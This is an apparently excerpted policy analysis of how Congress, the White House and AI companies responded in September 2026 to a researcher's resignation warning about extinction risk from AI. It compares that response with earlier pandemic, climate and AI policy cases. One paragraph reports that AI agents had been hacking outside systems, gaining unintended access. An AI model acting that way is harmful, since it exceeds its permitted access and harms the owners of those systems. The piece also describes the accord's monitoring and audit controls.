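MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and had spent four months at the company. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years, which may include his earlier time at OpenAI. Fortune also reports that 100 million people saw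 his posts.

Current employees of Anthropic supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Their support probably made the warning harder to dismiss as a former employee's complaint.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. There seems to be no exact count, but even 50 members would be less than a tenth of Congress. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up.

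Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans who responded, had real power over the agenda as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He used an appearance on the television programme *The View* to point to legislation on AI's catastrophic risks. The response was therefore not limited to backbenchers.

Johnson's control of the House schedule was decisive. He planned to use some of the little time left before the election for a narrow bill on data centres. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender reports. President Trump had already said he had no concerns about extinction, and the next day he called the idea a hoax.

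Many Democrats were also willing to wait. They expected to win at least one chamber in November and spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said AI should be among the next Congress's top priorities. Waiting would let the party write the law itself, so their promises to act later may have reflected real concern, electoral calculation or both.

A few senators tried to move faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley all had proposals but no timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the window to pass anything before the election was "essentially shut" by 16 September. Sanders held his private briefing for senators the same day.

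A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes in detail. It would:

- ban AI that exceeds human thinking across subjects or is capable of destroying humanity
- ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify themselves or to help design weapons of mass destruction
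- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules
- make developers submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public release
- require the government to seek international agreements on a ban

The bill went further than some campaigners wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including people in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

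### An accord but no law

On 29 September, exactly three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that it asks each company for four layers of protection:

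1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The executive order he signed that day bound federal agencies, but according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

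Even so, Trump had gone in 15 days from calling the danger a hoax to signing an agreement on how to limit it. He is more likely to have wanted to calm the alarm and make legislation seem unnecessary than to have changed his mind. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked the idea of global control of AI and again described its development as a race with China. Whatever his motive, he had done more than most members of Congress who ranked far above him on CeSIA's ladder of belief.

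Other factors besides Coxon also contributed to the accord. AI agents had been hacking outside systems for months, and Mascellino links disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to the accord's wording on unintended access. The White House also had its August framework to build on. It would probably have reached some agreement with the companies anyway, perhaps later and with less publicity. Without the warning, it is harder to explain why the president and so many executives signed the accord in public three weeks later.

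The administration kept working on the subject after the headlines faded. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. In December, the companies agreed with the Force to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards by 31 January. They also aim to hold the first board reviews by that date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

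By early December, a month after the midterms and a month before the Democrats' takeover, Congress had not enacted any of the main proposals:

| Proposal | Main idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme to test advanced AI | Pending since September 2025 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | Pending |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence | Pending since September |
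| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by the Democrat Lori Trahan; her former Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Introduced by the Democrat Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, with power to block releases | A discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
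| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed, but voluntary |

The last three bills are the most detailed. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, just as the next president took office.

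Three months is also too short to judge whether the alarm will produce a law. Solender cites big bipartisan laws that followed the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the Covid pandemic. Congress passed the infrastructure law ten months after the riot and the semiconductor law 18 months after it. On that timescale, an AI law passed between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028 could still count as a response to the events of September 2026, although by then it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the election.

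### Speed, necessity and duration

| Case | Who led | Time to main result | What it needed | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic plan | Specialists and senators, then Bush | About 3 months | A leader, with Congress for the money | Masks ran down by 2020; BARDA survived |
| Climate Change Act | Campaigners and some ministers, then voters and MPs | 42 months | Both leaders and the public | 18 years |
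| UK AI institute | Experts and company heads, then Sunak | About 5 months | A leader | 3 years, with a new name and emphasis |
| SB 53 | A state senator and advocates | About 20 months, counting from SB 1047 | A leader and a legislative majority | Just over a year since signing |
| Testing after Mythos | Officials and companies | A few months | Leaders and company consent | Less than a year |
| Accord of September 2026 | Company insiders, then ordinary legislators | 3 weeks | A leader, probably under public pressure | Just over two months |

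Leaders got plans, institutions and voluntary agreements within months because they could use powers they already had. The two laws took much longer, but a law would take longer than a plan whoever asked for it, so the difference does not show that public campaigns are slow. Still, the Big Ask took three and a half years even with a sympathetic government, strong scientific agreement and a well-known cause, which matters to a campaigner who expects dangerous AI within three years.

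The Climate Change Act is the only one of these cases that clearly needed a mass campaign. In California, public support may have made it easier for legislators to vote for SB 1047, but it did not prevent the veto. In September 2026, the alarm seems to have affected when Trump acted, but he and the companies chose what to do. The public had not asked for anything as specific as internal audit teams, and many of the legislators who responded wanted binding rules.

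Pressure from backbenchers can reverse a leader's position. lgonza cites the People's Pledge, a British campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for a referendum, defying the orders of Cameron, then prime minister. He promised one in January 2013. He also feared losing voters to the UK Independence Party, so the rebels may have mattered mainly as a sign of a larger threat. No comparable party is taking votes from the others over AI safety.

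Support among ordinary legislators can also shrink sharply in a single election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. The Climate Change Act remained in force throughout. Campaigners with a sympathetic majority therefore have good reason to get a law passed before an election, even if a later majority might pass a stronger one.

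### The cases nobody retells

People remember these cases because they led to action. The year Bush read about the 1918 flu, he spent far more public effort on a plan to let workers put part of their Social Security (state pension) contributions into private accounts. He toured the country to promote it, but Congress never voted on it. Anyone who cites the pandemic strategy as evidence that a president's attention is enough also has to explain that failure. Members of Congress feared how voters would react to the pension plan, while hardly anyone objected to preparing for flu.

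Some public campaigns have also failed and been forgotten. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors in Britain for its Climate Vote project and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, slightly more than the number of people who wrote letters for the Big Ask. But lgonza found only modest direct contact with politicians, including about 10,000 emails to candidates, and no comparable law followed.

Counting only successes can distort a comparison of leaders and the public. Suppose that 20 leaders become deeply interested in a neglected problem and four of them get a new policy, while 200 mass campaigns also produce four. A historian who collects only the successes will conclude that the two routes work equally well, even though leaders succeeded 20% of the time and campaigns 2%. Nobody has a full list of the attempts for AI, so either route could have the higher success rate.

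Later accounts make it harder to tell who moved policy. Politicians and their advisers like to describe a single decisive moment, and Bush reading a book on his ranch makes a better story than a year of departmental drafts. Townsend gave her account 15 years later, during the Covid pandemic, when former officials had a reason to emphasize how well they had prepared. ABC News described Bush as reading an advance copy, although the book had been on sale since early 2004. He may have had an early copy of the paperback. Sunak took paid advisory posts with Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, so his future recollections of Bletchley will need similar care. Campaign groups also have a reason to claim credit, because donors want to fund work that succeeds.

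A fairer study would start with issues that received attention and track what happened to them. For example, a researcher could list every promise in ten years of King's Speeches, including the AI law that Labour never introduced, and check which became policy and which had a public campaign behind them. For a single decision, documents written at the time are better evidence than interviews. The most useful document for September 2026 would be the White House's unpublished framework from August. If it already contained the audits and board committees that the companies accepted in the accord, Coxon's warning mostly changed the date of the announcement.
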